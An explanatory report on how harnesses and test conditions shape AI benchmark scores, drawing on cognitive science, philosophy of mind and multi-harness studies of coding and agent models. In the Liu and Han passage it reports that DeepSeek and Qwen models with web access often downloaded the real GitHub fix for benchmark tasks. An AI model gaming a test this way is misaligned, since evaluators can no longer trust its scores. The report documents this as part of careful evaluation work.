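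Objects did not improve every measure of performance. In another experiment in the thesis, 53 people solved a puzzle about ferrying three wolves and three chickens across a river. On their first attempt, those who moved plastic figures took 494 seconds on average, and those who only named their moves took 464. The people with figures took less time per move but made more moves, about 27 against 21. On these averages, the figures seem to help if an evaluator scores time per move, but not if the score is total time or number of moves, both of which were higher with the figures.

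### What a change of materials does to a ranking

If new materials raise everyone's score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. Suppose one person gets 80% of sums right with hands flat on the table and another gets 60%. If tokens add 5 points to the first score and 20 to the second, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, and chance can more easily reverse the order on a short test. If tokens instead add 30 points to the second score, the order reverses even without chance. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of the materials differs from one solver to another.

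Guthrie concludes that handling objects "appeared to diminish individual differences" in mathematical skill. In the first experiment, people who did better on a timed arithmetic test made smaller errors, and this correlation weakened from about −0.45 with hands flat to about −0.34 with tokens. (A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect linear relation, with errors shrinking as skill rose, and 0 would mean no linear relation.) But the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap considerably. The correlation with self-rated number skills weakened more clearly, from −0.29 to roughly zero. In the second experiment, the correlation with self-rated skills strengthened instead, from −0.13 to −0.35.

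The spread of scores in the second experiment is better evidence for compression. It fell from 30 points with hands flat to 22 with tokens. On a test of five equally hard sums, people of identical ability would still differ by chance. If each had a 69% probability of getting any one sum right, the standard deviation of their scores would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.69 \times 0.31}{5}} \approx 0.21$$

or 21 points. The token scores were hardly more spread out than that, so they said little about who was better at adding up. With hands flat, the corresponding chance figure is 22 points and the observed spread was 30, which leaves more room for real differences between people.

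There is also some sign that people's ranking changes with the materials. People who made large errors with their hands flat also tended to make large errors when pointing (a correlation of 0.56) and when using tokens (0.46), but with pen and paper the correlation was only 0.13. All these figures are noisy because each condition had only five sums, but the short test alone doesn't explain why pen and paper stands out. Crossing out and copying numbers may require abilities that the other conditions do not.

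A bigger reversal is possible between solvers of different kinds. Norman, in *The Power of Representation*, describes a game in which two players take turns choosing digits from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Most people find it hard to keep track of. The digits can also go in a grid:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 |

Every winning set of three is now a straight line, and the game is noughts and crosses, which people can play by looking. Norman argues that the arithmetic version would be easier for a computer, because in noughts and crosses it would have to work out which marks lie in a line. The program he describes is imagined, and a programmer could avoid the difficulty by storing a list of the eight lines. The argument still shows why a version that is easier for people need not be easier for a machine.

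The experiments used small puzzles and simple sums, and most participants were students. The explanations also depend on human limits, such as how many rules a person can hold in mind while planning, or how fast someone can imagine a shape turning. A language model can have all the rules in its input at every step, so materials that relieve a person's memory might not help the model. It may also need help with things that people find easy.

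## From theories of human work to claims about scores: the argument and its critics

Because the laboratory results depend partly on human limits, they do not automatically apply to benchmarks. The argument that leads from people at work to benchmark scores has eight steps:

1. What people achieve depends on the tools, materials, instructions and division of labour around them.
2. What a model achieves in a benchmark depends on its surroundings in a similar way.
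3. Evaluators choose those surroundings and could reasonably have chosen others.
4. So a benchmark score depends partly on the supplied conditions.
5. Conditions that help one model may do less for another, or hinder it.
6. So a change of conditions can change the ranking.
7. A model never does anything except under some conditions.
8. So a model has no ability apart from its conditions.

Step 4 is the weak conclusion, step 6 the middle one and step 8 the strong one.

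### Which steps hold

The studies of pilots, shoppers and puzzle solvers support step 1, at least for the tasks they cover. A model can read and act only through its harness, which is a reason to accept step 2 without relying on an analogy to human psychology. Without the shell and the file editor, the model in the Open Library task could not open a file, however well it programs. Step 3 is plainly true, since evaluators have set different limits on the same benchmark, such as 50 turns and 250 steps.

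The weak conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the studies of people, which are more useful as a source of hypotheses about which conditions to vary. Suchman's copier users said aloud what had gone wrong and nobody answered, which is a reason to test models with someone they can ask for help. Hutchins's second pilot checks the first pilot's work, which is a reason to test models with a checker too.

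Step 5 is an empirical claim. The experiments on people give only hints of it, such as the weak correlation between how well people add with a pen and how well they add with their hands flat on the table. Direct evidence requires experiments that run several models in several harnesses.

Step 7 is true, but step 8 does not follow from it. Salt dissolves only in a liquid, but its solubility in water still distinguishes it from sand.

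### What evidence would count

| Conclusion | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: conditions affect scores | One model's score changes by more than reruns would explain | Scores stay within rerun variation across the conditions that evaluators really use |
| Middle: conditions affect models differently | The gap between two models changes by more than reruns would explain, or their order reverses | All the models gain or lose about the same amount |
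| Strong: no ability apart from conditions | No decisive result | No decisive result |

The weak conclusion is trivially true for extreme changes, because a model with no tools scores zero on the Open Library task. The useful question is how much scores differ between settings a competent evaluator might choose.

Testing the middle conclusion takes at least two models and two sets of conditions. Suppose that model A scores 60% under conditions 1 and 40% under conditions 2, while model B scores 50% under both. If $S(A,1)$ stands for A's score under conditions 1, the interaction is the change in the gap between them:

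$$[S(A,1)-S(B,1)]-[S(A,2)-S(B,2)] = 10-(-10) = 20 \text{ points}$$

A change in the gap between two models' scores can be misleading near the top of the scale. If one model scores 95% and another 75%, a helpful tool can add at most 5 points to the higher score and 25 to the lower one, so the gap may shrink even if the tool suits both models equally well. A reversal in the ranking is stronger evidence that the tool suits one model better, because the ceiling alone cannot reverse the order.

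Data cannot settle the strong conclusion in the same way. If a model scores 60% under every set of conditions anyone tries, people who believe it has a stable ability will take the scores as support, while supporters of the strong conclusion will reply that every test still supplied some conditions. If the scores vary widely, the supporters will say there is no stable ability to find, and their opponents will say poor conditions hid it.

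The strong conclusion cannot be literally true, given how language models work. After training, the network's weights determine, for every possible input $x$, the probability $P(y \mid x)$ that the model will continue it with the text $y$. That whole function is a property of the model. The harness and the benchmark determine which inputs the model receives and what happens to its outputs.

The function isn't a score, however. To give a model a single number for its ability, someone has to decide how much each set of conditions counts:

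$$\text{ability}(A)=\sum_{c} w_c\,S(A,c)$$

The weights $w_c$ add up to 1. In the example, equal weights give both models 50%. If conditions 1 count for 80%, A leads by 56 to 50; if they count for 20%, B leads by 50 to 44. Without an interaction, the gap between the models would be the same with any weights. A modest version of the strong conclusion therefore holds wherever rankings reverse: there is no answer to which model is better until someone says which conditions matter.

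*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, defends a bolder version for generative AI. It argues that prompting and evaluation help produce the behaviour they measure, and that the model contains no fixed answers beforehand. In 2022, Johnson asked LaMDA, a Google language model, nearly equivalent questions about family, and its answers diverged depending on whether the wording was "important", "not important" or "unimportant". This is good evidence that LaMDA had no single stored opinion, but its tendency to answer each wording in a particular way was still a property of the network. Questions about values also have no correct answer for a model to give, whereas a programming task has tests that the code passes or fails.

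### Do plans already explain situated behaviour?

Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, argue that the situated theorists' findings did not require a new theory. Herbert Simon was one of the founders of AI, and he and Vera defend the older view that thinking consists of processing symbols. They define a symbol as any pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and use to refer to something, such as an object or a movement. A symbol doesn't have to be a word, and the person using it doesn't have to be aware of it.

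When a driver follows a bend, the brain turns a complicated scene into a pattern meaning that the road curves left. A stored rule links that pattern to another, which starts the arm movements. The driver is aware only of following the road, and seems to act without any internal model of the world. Vera and Simon reply that the link between seeing and steering seems direct only because so much processing has reduced the scene to one pattern and the arm movements to another.

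Vera and Simon treat plans in a similar way. Suchman's book describes a canoeist who plans a route through rapids and then, once in the current, drops the plan and relies on skill. They reply that a good plan consists of a rough route, ways of recovering from a deviation, and the aim of getting back to the route afterwards, rather than a fixed sequence of strokes. They call such a plan a strategy, because the canoeist uses it to choose each action according to what is visible at that moment. Similarly, a chess master looks many moves ahead to choose only one, then thinks again after the opponent replies. Vera and Simon read Suchman as saying that plans have almost no influence on action under way. This reading is harsher than her comparison of a plan to a map, and they admit that she softens the claim on the same page.

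None of this undermines the weak or the middle conclusion. Vera and Simon hold that memory supplies half the context of behaviour and the environment the other half. If a strategy selects actions according to current information, changing the information should change the actions. What they reject is the demand for a new unit of analysis. A coding agent that reads a test result, picks a command and reads the next result fits their description of a strategy well. An evaluator who agrees with them could study the model's strategies and treat the harness as a source of inputs.

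Clancey (1993), in a reply also titled *Situated Action*, accepts that symbolic programs can describe human behaviour and even control a useful robot, but argues that it is a mistake to treat the description as the mechanism. Vera and Simon had claimed that DNA represents information symbolically. Clancey answers that DNA is a code for the biologist who reads it, but that the organism carrying it does not interpret it as meaning anything. If "symbol system" is defined so broadly that it covers vending machines, cats and people, the term no longer helps explain how they differ.

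Clancey proposes that people adapt their categories slightly every time they see or speak, rather than looking up stored ones, so someone who reads a recipe is working out what it means in their particular kitchen. The programs of the time could use only the categories their programmers had given them. MYCIN, an early medical program, asked its users for facts about a patient and applied rules to the answers. It could store the fact that pregnancy weakens a patient's defences, but the user had to judge whether a woman who had missed a period should count as pregnant. A test that credited MYCIN with every correct result would have included some of the users' judgement in the program's score.

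Language models do not fit neatly on either side of this dispute. Unlike MYCIN, they do not use categories that programmers wrote by hand. But a model's weights normally stay the same while it works, so it does not relearn with every act in Clancey's sense, even though its input keeps changing. Clancey's reason for tying human ability to circumstances therefore cannot simply be reused for models, but the warning about descriptions still applies. A score of 43.6% describes how a system behaved, and attributing that behavior to an ability inside the model is a further claim.

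### The mathematician's pencil

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa ask, "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" They say the philosopher Andy Clark is committed to answering that it was coupled to the mathematician.

The target of the joke is the extended mind hypothesis, which Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. Their main example is Otto, who has mild Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga, whose memory is sound, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that a process outside the head should count as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head. On this principle, Otto's notebook is part of his memory. The notebook resembles Hutchins's speed bugs, and the hypothesis would philosophically support the idea that a harness can be part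 of what thinks.

Adams and Aizawa object that a causal connection between two things does not make one a part of the other. They call the mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. Aizawa's *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010) repeats an example from their earlier work. The kidney filters blood only because the heart pumps it there through vessels of a suitable size, but the filtering happens in the kidney and not throughout the circulatory system.

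They argue that deciding where thinking happens requires a theory of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that cognition involves "non-derived" content, which, unlike the meaning of a stop sign, does not come from social convention. They add that brains and tools process information by different principles. A DVD player, for example, processes information but cannot recognise a face. They base this conclusion on current evidence and accept that it could turn out to be wrong. They also concede that psychology has no settled theory of what counts as cognitive.

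Clark, in *Supersizing the Mind*, replies with a parallel joke about a neuron in the visual area V4 that thinks there is a spiral because it is coupled to a monkey. A neuron doesn't think, but it is part of a system that does, and Clark says the same is true of the pencil. The issue is when an object acts as part of a larger cognitive routine, since not every connection is enough. The resource has to be reliably available, easy to consult and trusted more or less automatically. Clark and Chalmers were less sure about a further condition, that the person consciously endorsed its contents at some earlier time. These conditions include Otto's notebook but exclude a book on a shelf at home.

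Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, advises Clark's side to accept the charge but deny that it is a fallacy, because they propose to use the right kind of coupling to decide where a cognitive system ends. Piredda also points out that requiring some non-derived content doesn't exclude the notebook, since Otto's brain is still involved and can supply it. Aizawa answers the neuron joke by saying that the original argument was about processes rather than objects, and that calling one hemisphere of a brain cognitive makes perfect sense.

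Clark's conditions apply fairly clearly to some parts of a harness. There is a good case that the record of earlier turns is equivalent to Otto's notebook, because it is always in the model's input, the model uses it without being told to, and the model wrote much of it. The hidden tests don't meet the conditions, because the model never sees them. Adams and Aizawa's test is harder to apply. If the contents of a model's internal states derive from human conventions, then by their standard neither the model nor the harness thinks, so the test doesn't distinguish them.

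Evaluators can leave the matter open. The philosopher Michael Wheeler distinguishes two views using the example of a person who moves jigsaw pieces around to see how they fit. On the embedded view the pieces help the thinking, and on the extended view they are part of it. The weak and middle conclusions need only the embedded view, which Adams and Aizawa do not dispute. By analogy, a kidney filters less blood when the heart pumps weakly, so a doctor who measures the kidney's output needs to know about the heart even though the filtering happens in the kidney.

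### Abilities that a test can hide

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (what someone can do) from performance (what they do on a particular occasion). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the terms to the linguist Noam Chomsky. A person who knows English grammar can still garble a sentence when tired. If models are like this, a drop in score under bad conditions is not a loss of ability.

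*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) summarises two papers that apply the distinction to AI. Firestone (2020) argues that a difference in performance between people and machines may come from how researchers give them the task rather than from a difference in competence. Hu and Frank (2024) show that a model can fail a test because the test makes demands beyond the ability it is meant to measure.

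False-belief tests measure whether someone understands that another person can believe something untrue. A base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, may be unable to answer in the required format. It may still give a higher probability to the correct ending of the test story than to the wrong one. *Agentic Large Language Models* counts this as evidence of the competence.

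*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) attributes one model's low score on the n-back test to a failure to understand the task rather than to limited memory. The test presents a series of items and requires the person or model to keep track of the one that came *n* places earlier. The model belonged to the weakest group, which scored 20% or less when *n* was two or three. To tell which task each model was following, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to continuations consistent with one, two and three places back.

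People can look incompetent for similar reasons. Ying and colleagues had 117 people judge items from nine AI benchmarks. On one that asks whether a remark is supportive, people's answers matched the official labels only 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Wrong labels are a much more plausible explanation than people being unable to recognise support.

The role a test assigns to the model can also limit what the test reveals. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) observes that researchers usually test language models either as listeners, who interpret a remark, or as speakers, who produce one. Researchers then often describe the result as general competence without testing the other role.

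These cases give the best grounds for rejecting the strong conclusion, because they presuppose that the model has the ability whether or not a test brings it out. They also fit the middle conclusion well, because if one model struggles with a tool format and another does not, changing the format can change which model scores higher while both models' abilities stay the same.

The defence can excuse any failure, so to use it honestly, a researcher has to name the obstacle, remove it and show that the score rises for the stated reason. Removing obstacles can also go too far. A model given the finished Google Books code along with the Open Library task would pass by copying that code. Passing a single test doesn't establish an ability either, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes.

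*XCOMPS* (2025), a multilingual benchmark of sentence pairs, suggests a way round the obstacles. It argues that answers to prompts measure performance, while patterns of activity inside the network measure competence directly. But researchers who read those patterns still have to choose the sentences, the network layers and a decoding method. The information they decode may also play no part in what the model writes.

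Someone has to decide which of a benchmark's demands belong to the ability being measured. GPT-5, for example, misused its tools on SWE-Bench Pro. If an evaluator wants to measure programming knowledge, the tools interfered with the measurement, but if the question is whether GPT-5 can do a programmer's job on a computer, the failures count because using the tools is part of that ability.

### A model trained inside a harness

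The argument so far has treated the model and the harness as separate parts that an evaluator combines. They are less separate if a developer trains the model on tasks in one particular harness and reinforces its successful attempts. The weights then come to reflect that harness's command names, error messages and way of ending a run.

People also carry over habits from old equipment. The copier users who loaded only the first page were doing as they had on earlier machines, and a pilot who has flown one airliner for years brings its procedures to the next. The analogy between people and models holds up well here, but it is weaker for later learning. A pilot in an unfamiliar cockpit keeps learning, while a deployed model must rely on fixed weights and whatever information it gets from its input during the run.

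Training of this kind makes the middle conclusion more plausible, since each model would tend to do best in surroundings that resemble its own training. It also complicates the common remedy of giving every model the same harness. The shared harness may resemble one model's training more than another's, so the comparison measures that resemblance along with ability. Training a model in many different harnesses could instead make it less sensitive to the choice of harness.

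A developer could find out by testing the model before and after the training, both in the training harness and in one it has never used. If the score rises only in the training harness, the model has learned to fit that harness, but if it rises by as much in the unfamiliar one, the model has learned something it can use in other harnesses.

### A benchmark as a theory of the ability

Theodore Kalaitzidis of Brown University also discusses optimising systems for their test conditions in *The Evaluation Trap* (2026). Kalaitzidis argues that every benchmark embodies a theory of the ability it tests, because its designers have to decide what counts as evidence that the ability is present or absent. Developers then optimise for the benchmark, and in time the field comes to understand the ability as whatever the benchmark measures. Kalaitzidis distinguishes this from Goodhart's law, the observation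 that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. Goodhart's law assumes that the real target stays the same, whereas Kalaitzidis argues that the field's idea of the target changes too.

The proposed remedy is an audit in four steps:

1. State the ability that the developers claim.
2. Identify the theory of that ability on which the claim relies.
3. Work out what the theory requires of the system and its environment.
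4. Check whether the test can tell a system with the ability from one that succeeds in some simpler way.

Kalaitzidis tries the audit on a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI that learns autonomously. They claim that such a system would learn from the real world without people managing its training. In the second step, Kalaitzidis finds that this claim draws on several theories of learning, including cybernetics, which explains learning as the correction of errors through feedback, and the situated tradition of Lave. The third step sets out requirements such as live feedback from the environment and skill that responds to its setting. The proposal's tests count how many trials a system needs to learn a task compared with a person, and how many hours of exposure it needs to reach a child's level of language. In the fourth step, Kalaitzidis concludes that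 a system could pass both tests without learning in the required way. For cybernetics, Kalaitzidis suggests repairing the tests by interrupting the feedback to see whether learning suffers.

Context blindness is one of the faults that the audit looks for. A benchmark that never varies the context cannot show whether a system has a general skill or has become good at that one set of tasks. SWE-Bench Pro has this fault if its scores are used to claim that a model can do a software engineer's work. Every run supplies written requirements and gives the model nobody to ask, so a model that could never find out what a user wanted would not score any lower. The test is a much better match for the narrower claim that a system can write code to a detailed specification.

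The point about context blindness follows from logic and needs no new data. Scores from a single set of conditions contain no information about how other conditions would affect scores. For the same reason, the argument cannot show that other conditions would make a difference, and a context-blind benchmark might still rank models correctly everywhere. A worked audit of one proposal also does not show that benchmarks have changed what the field means by an ability. Showing that would take historical evidence.

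The method has two limits. It tests whether a system has the right mechanism, which may not matter to a company that only wants working code. Kalaitzidis acknowledges that the audit applies to claims about mechanisms rather than behaviour. The treatment of situated theories is also awkward. Kalaitzidis says that, under these theories, competence cannot be separated from its context and transferred, but then asks for stable performance across changing contexts as evidence of the skill they describe. Anyone who accepts that competence is tied to its context would not expect such stability, and finding it would be a reason to credit the system with a transferable ability.

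Kalaitzidis says people should reject the method if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions at least as well as tests designed through the audit. *The Evaluation Trap* does not make that comparison, and it describes the audit's results as candidate criteria that still need empirical testing.

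## Experiments that run the same models in different harnesses

To find out whether some harnesses suit some models better than others, researchers need to test every pairing of several models and several harnesses. Zhang and colleagues did this in a paper published in May 2026. They argue that on long tasks the harness often affects the score more than the model does, at least among leading models of similar ability. Long tasks here are those that take many steps and leave the model with errors to recover from along the way. In most other studies of this kind, the model matters more than the harness, and much of the disagreement comes from which models and harnesses each group chose.

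### Harness variance and model variance

Write $B(M,H)$ for the score of model $M$ in harness $H$. Zhang and colleagues compare two quantities:

$$HV(M)=\mathrm{Var}_H[B(M,H)] \qquad MV(H)=\mathrm{Var}_M[B(M,H)]$$

Harness variance (HV) measures how widely one model's scores spread across harnesses. Model variance (MV) measures how widely different models' scores spread within one harness. A variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Here is an invented example with two models and two harnesses.

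| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Harness variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 62 | 36 |
| Model B | 54 | 58 | 4 |
| Model variance | 4 | 4 | |

Model A averages 56, and both its scores are 6 points from that average, so its variance across harnesses is 36. Model B has the same average, but its scores are 2 points from it, so its variance is 4. The average harness variance is therefore 20. In each harness the models are 4 points apart, so each is 2 points from their midpoint and the model variance is 4. By this measure, the harness matters five times as much as the model. The ranking also reverses, with B ahead in harness 1 and A ahead in harness 2.

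The two averages overlap, however. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, prove that each of them contains the interaction:

$$\overline{HV}=V_H+V_{MH} \qquad \overline{MV}=V_M+V_{MH}$$

$V_H$ is the variance of the harnesses' average scores, $V_M$ is the variance of the models' average scores, and $V_{MH}$ is the interaction. In the example, the harnesses average 52 and 60, so $V_H$ is 16. Both models average 56, so $V_M$ is zero, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 4. The interaction adds equally to average HV and average MV, so average HV exceeds average MV exactly when $V_H$ exceeds $V_M$. The comparison therefore leaves out the interaction, which is necessary for any ranking to reverse.

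### Three models in three purpose-built harnesses

Zhang and colleagues draw part of their evidence from public leaderboards. On SWE-Bench Pro, six leading models in the benchmark's standard harness scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, a range of 4.9 points. Claude Opus 4.5 had the top score, and it reached 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. That difference of 9.5 points is about twice the range across the six models. The comparison is lopsided because it sets one model in one favourable harness against a whole field. Zhang and colleagues accept that a cause cannot be isolated from such figures, since teams with different budgets built the harnesses.

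Their own experiment is better evidence. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice in each of three harnesses they configured for the purpose. The minimal harness keeps every earlier step in the model's input, passes on raw error messages and does not retry failed tool calls. The improved harness summarises older steps, shortens the tool descriptions and retries failed calls. The full harness also checks the work after each step, monitors for loops and can return to an earlier state.

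| Tasks resolved (%) | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Harness variance averages 18.5 and model variance 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. Failures recorded in the logs may explain the difference. In the minimal harness, models often found a plausible fix and then ran out of their 50 steps, lost track of what they had learned, or broke working code. The full harness caught failed edits and useless test commands before the model submitted.

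Chance is unlikely to explain gains of 8.5 to 13 points in all three models. But the study's design inflates the 7.8 ratio, because Zhang and colleagues picked models that lay within a point of each other on a coding leaderboard and built the harnesses to differ in the qualities that matter in their theory. They do not claim that the ratio would hold elsewhere. They also count six reversals among the nine possible comparisons of two models across two harnesses, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

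Zhang and colleagues say their thesis would be refuted by a grid of comparable models on long tasks in which average model variance exceeds average harness variance. This test does not quite match their claim, because they also state the thesis as the harness effect and the interaction together outweighing the model effect. If $V_M$ were 10 and the harness effect and interaction were 6 each, the test would go against them (16 to 12), but that version of the thesis would still hold (12 to 10). The word "comparable" is a larger problem. They acknowledge that they have no formal definition of it, and that the leaderboards they used to judge it also depend on harnesses. A defender of the thesis could therefore dismiss almost any contrary result by saying that the models were not comparable.

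### How chance can look like a harness effect

A harness comparison on few tasks can show a large gap by chance. In *τ*-bench, a model acts as a customer service agent for a simulated user. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models in the four harnesses that come with the benchmark. Changing only the harness moved one model's score by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed the models' ranking. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another.

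Each pairing attempted only 15 tasks, once each, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. Suppose every model had a 50% chance of solving each of eight tasks, and the other seven always came out the same way. Even if all four harnesses were identical, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one of the three models would show a swing of four tasks or more. The real share of such uncertain tasks may be lower, but the study estimates that the noise in a single attempt is about as large as the swing, and its significance tests found no reliable difference.

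Adding tasks reduces this problem, but reruns measure it, so Liu and Han built their study around reruns. They ran seven models in three harnesses as users get them: Claude Code, the open-source product OpenCode, and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted 445 others. Liu and Han reran every model in at least one harness, and five of the seven in all three. They also blocked web access because, in early runs that allowed it, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix from GitHub, so those scores did not measure the models' ability to solve the tasks.

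They measure the flip rate, the share of tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. Changing the harness also means a new run, so some tasks will flip even if the harnesses are equally good. On the hardest tasks, the median flip rate was 13% between reruns, 13% between harnesses and 26% between models. A model also edited nearly the same files in two attempts at a task, whether or not the harness changed, while the files edited by different models overlapped less.

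Flips mostly cancel out, though not exactly. If three tasks go from pass to fail and three from fail to pass, the score stays the same. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the model's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that anyone who had done only that run would have reported as a harness effect. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

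Liu and Han calculate that a comparison with 445 tasks and one run on each side would detect a gap of about 5 points 80% of the time. With 45 tasks, it would detect a 13-point gap only about half the time, and many published harness gains are smaller than that. On 100 tasks, even if only 7% of results flipped between runs, the score would typically shift by two or three points. In the grid with purpose-built harnesses, no score shifted by more than one point, so its reruns agree unusually well.

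### Coding models in harnesses that people use

Little of the general harness effect remained after Liu and Han accounted for variation between reruns. On the larger set of tasks, the average scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models differed by 0.2 points, although one sends the most text with every step and the other the least. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses running the same model, the results ruled out a true difference of more than 5 points.

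The exceptions were specific pairings of model and harness. Qwen3.8-27B's resolve rate was 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The likely cause is a limit on the length of one reply. When a reply hits the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue and OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended when a reply hit the limit, and 33 of them failed. With a higher limit, passes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This supports the explanation, but chance could also produce a rise of that size.

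With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points across two runs on the 45 hardest tasks, but by less than 2 points on the larger set. Liu and Han made 21 such comparisons on the small set, so a few large gaps would appear by chance. The loss with Qwen3.8-27B is better established than the win with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reached a similar result on a cleaned version of the benchmark. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks, leaving 642, and ran three models in three harnesses, counting one attempt per task.

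| Tasks resolved (%) | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Two of the models' scores barely changed. Inkling lost 5.8 to 7.5 points in Pi, a harness that, like OpenCode, adds separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. Dan and colleagues attribute 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded to the harness, 2.7% to the model, 0.4% to the interaction between the two and 32% to the choice of task. The remaining 65% is variation from task to task and run to run, which they could not divide further because they never reran a whole model-harness pairing. These are shares of the variation in single outcomes, so they look much smaller than shares of the variation in average scores would.

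The ceiling also limits how much scores can differ in this grid, since two of the three models resolve about 96% of the tasks or more in every harness. Inkling's scores had the most room to vary, and they did. Dan and colleagues also found 13 attempts that failed because Pi and OpenCode had put a different version of Node in the model's path than the grader used. When the model rebuilt a component with that version, the grader crashed. Some apparent harness effects are just faults in how someone connected the harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite an extreme case from another group's study, in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

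### Everyday errands

Coding agents may be a special case, because they all work in much the same way, by reading files, editing them and running tests. For *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 tasks of the kind people give a personal assistant, such as finding a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at. The model has to work from a folder of emails, receipts and outdated listings. Eleven models attempted every task nine times in each of five harnesses, and a twelfth ran in four of them.

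Averaged over the eleven models, scores hardly differ between harnesses. OpenClaw, Pi, Hermes and Codex all average between 45.0% and 45.2%, and Claude Code averages 42.9%. The models' averages range from 18.8% to 62.5%. The model accounts for 95.7% of the variance in average scores, the interaction between model and harness for 4.0%, and the harness for 0.4%. Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, and several co-authors maintain that harness, which ranked first by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

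As those shares suggest, the harness is close to irrelevant when choosing between a strong model and a weak one, but it matters when choosing among the best models.

| Attempts passed (%) | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 55.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.6 | 53.2 |

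GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but trails it by 7.6 in Claude Code. For these three models alone, harness variance averages 11.7 and model variance 5.3, so the claim that the harness matters more holds. This is mostly because of Claude Code, without which both figures fall to about 2.2.

The grading rules also affect the comparison. The restaurant task requires the reply to name the files behind its recommendation. GPT-6.1 Sol failed eight of its nine attempts in Codex only because it didn't name them, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria on naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Codex rose from fourth place to first. GPT-6.1 Sol itself graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and it agreed with people on about 90% of the individual criteria they checked.

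### Are stronger models less sensitive?

Weak models might depend more on the harness than capable ones do. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) can test this because it has a grid of ten models and seven harnesses. It covers 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or collecting application documents. The score for each task is the weighted share of its parts that the agent completes correctly, or zero if the agent breaks a safety rule. Each pairing of model and harness had one run.

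Models with higher average scores tended to vary less across harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without the model whose scores varied most. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, and it scored between 69.8 and 73.1 in six of the seven harnesses. Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest model, scored from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode.

The results differ when only fully completed tasks count. GPT-5.6 Sol finished every part of 23.0% of the tasks in Claude Code and 32.1% in Hermes. GLM-5.3 ranged from 22.3% in Codex to 35.8% in OpenCode. A model that gets most parts of a task right in any harness can still miss one, for instance by omitting a required clause from a report whose main decision is correct. Strong models may therefore stay sensitive to the harness in a benchmark like SWE-Bench Pro, where a task counts only if every test passes.

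The runs were not repeated, so some of this could be luck. If 13% of outcomes flipped between reruns, as on Liu and Han's hardest tasks, the highest and lowest scores from seven runs of one unchanged system on 274 tasks would differ by about 4 points on average. The ranges of 9 and 13 points are well beyond that. Yao and colleagues also picked the best harness for each model on one part of the tasks and checked the choice on the rest. Compared with using a single harness for all models, this left the average score almost unchanged and raised the rate of complete work by about 2.6 points, much less than the widest gaps suggest.

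The collapse of Qwen3.8-27B in Goose can be partly explained by its calls to tools that did not exist. Goose has no tool for reading text files, because models can do that through the shell. In 261 runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, the Qwen model called nonexistent tools 69 times, and 68 of those calls were for "read" or "read_file". Other models used the shell instead. Even when the Qwen model found another way to read the files, it sometimes failed to continue with the task. Its calls to missing tools resemble the habits that copier users brought from earlier machines, although nobody has shown that the Qwen model learned its habit in a particular harness.

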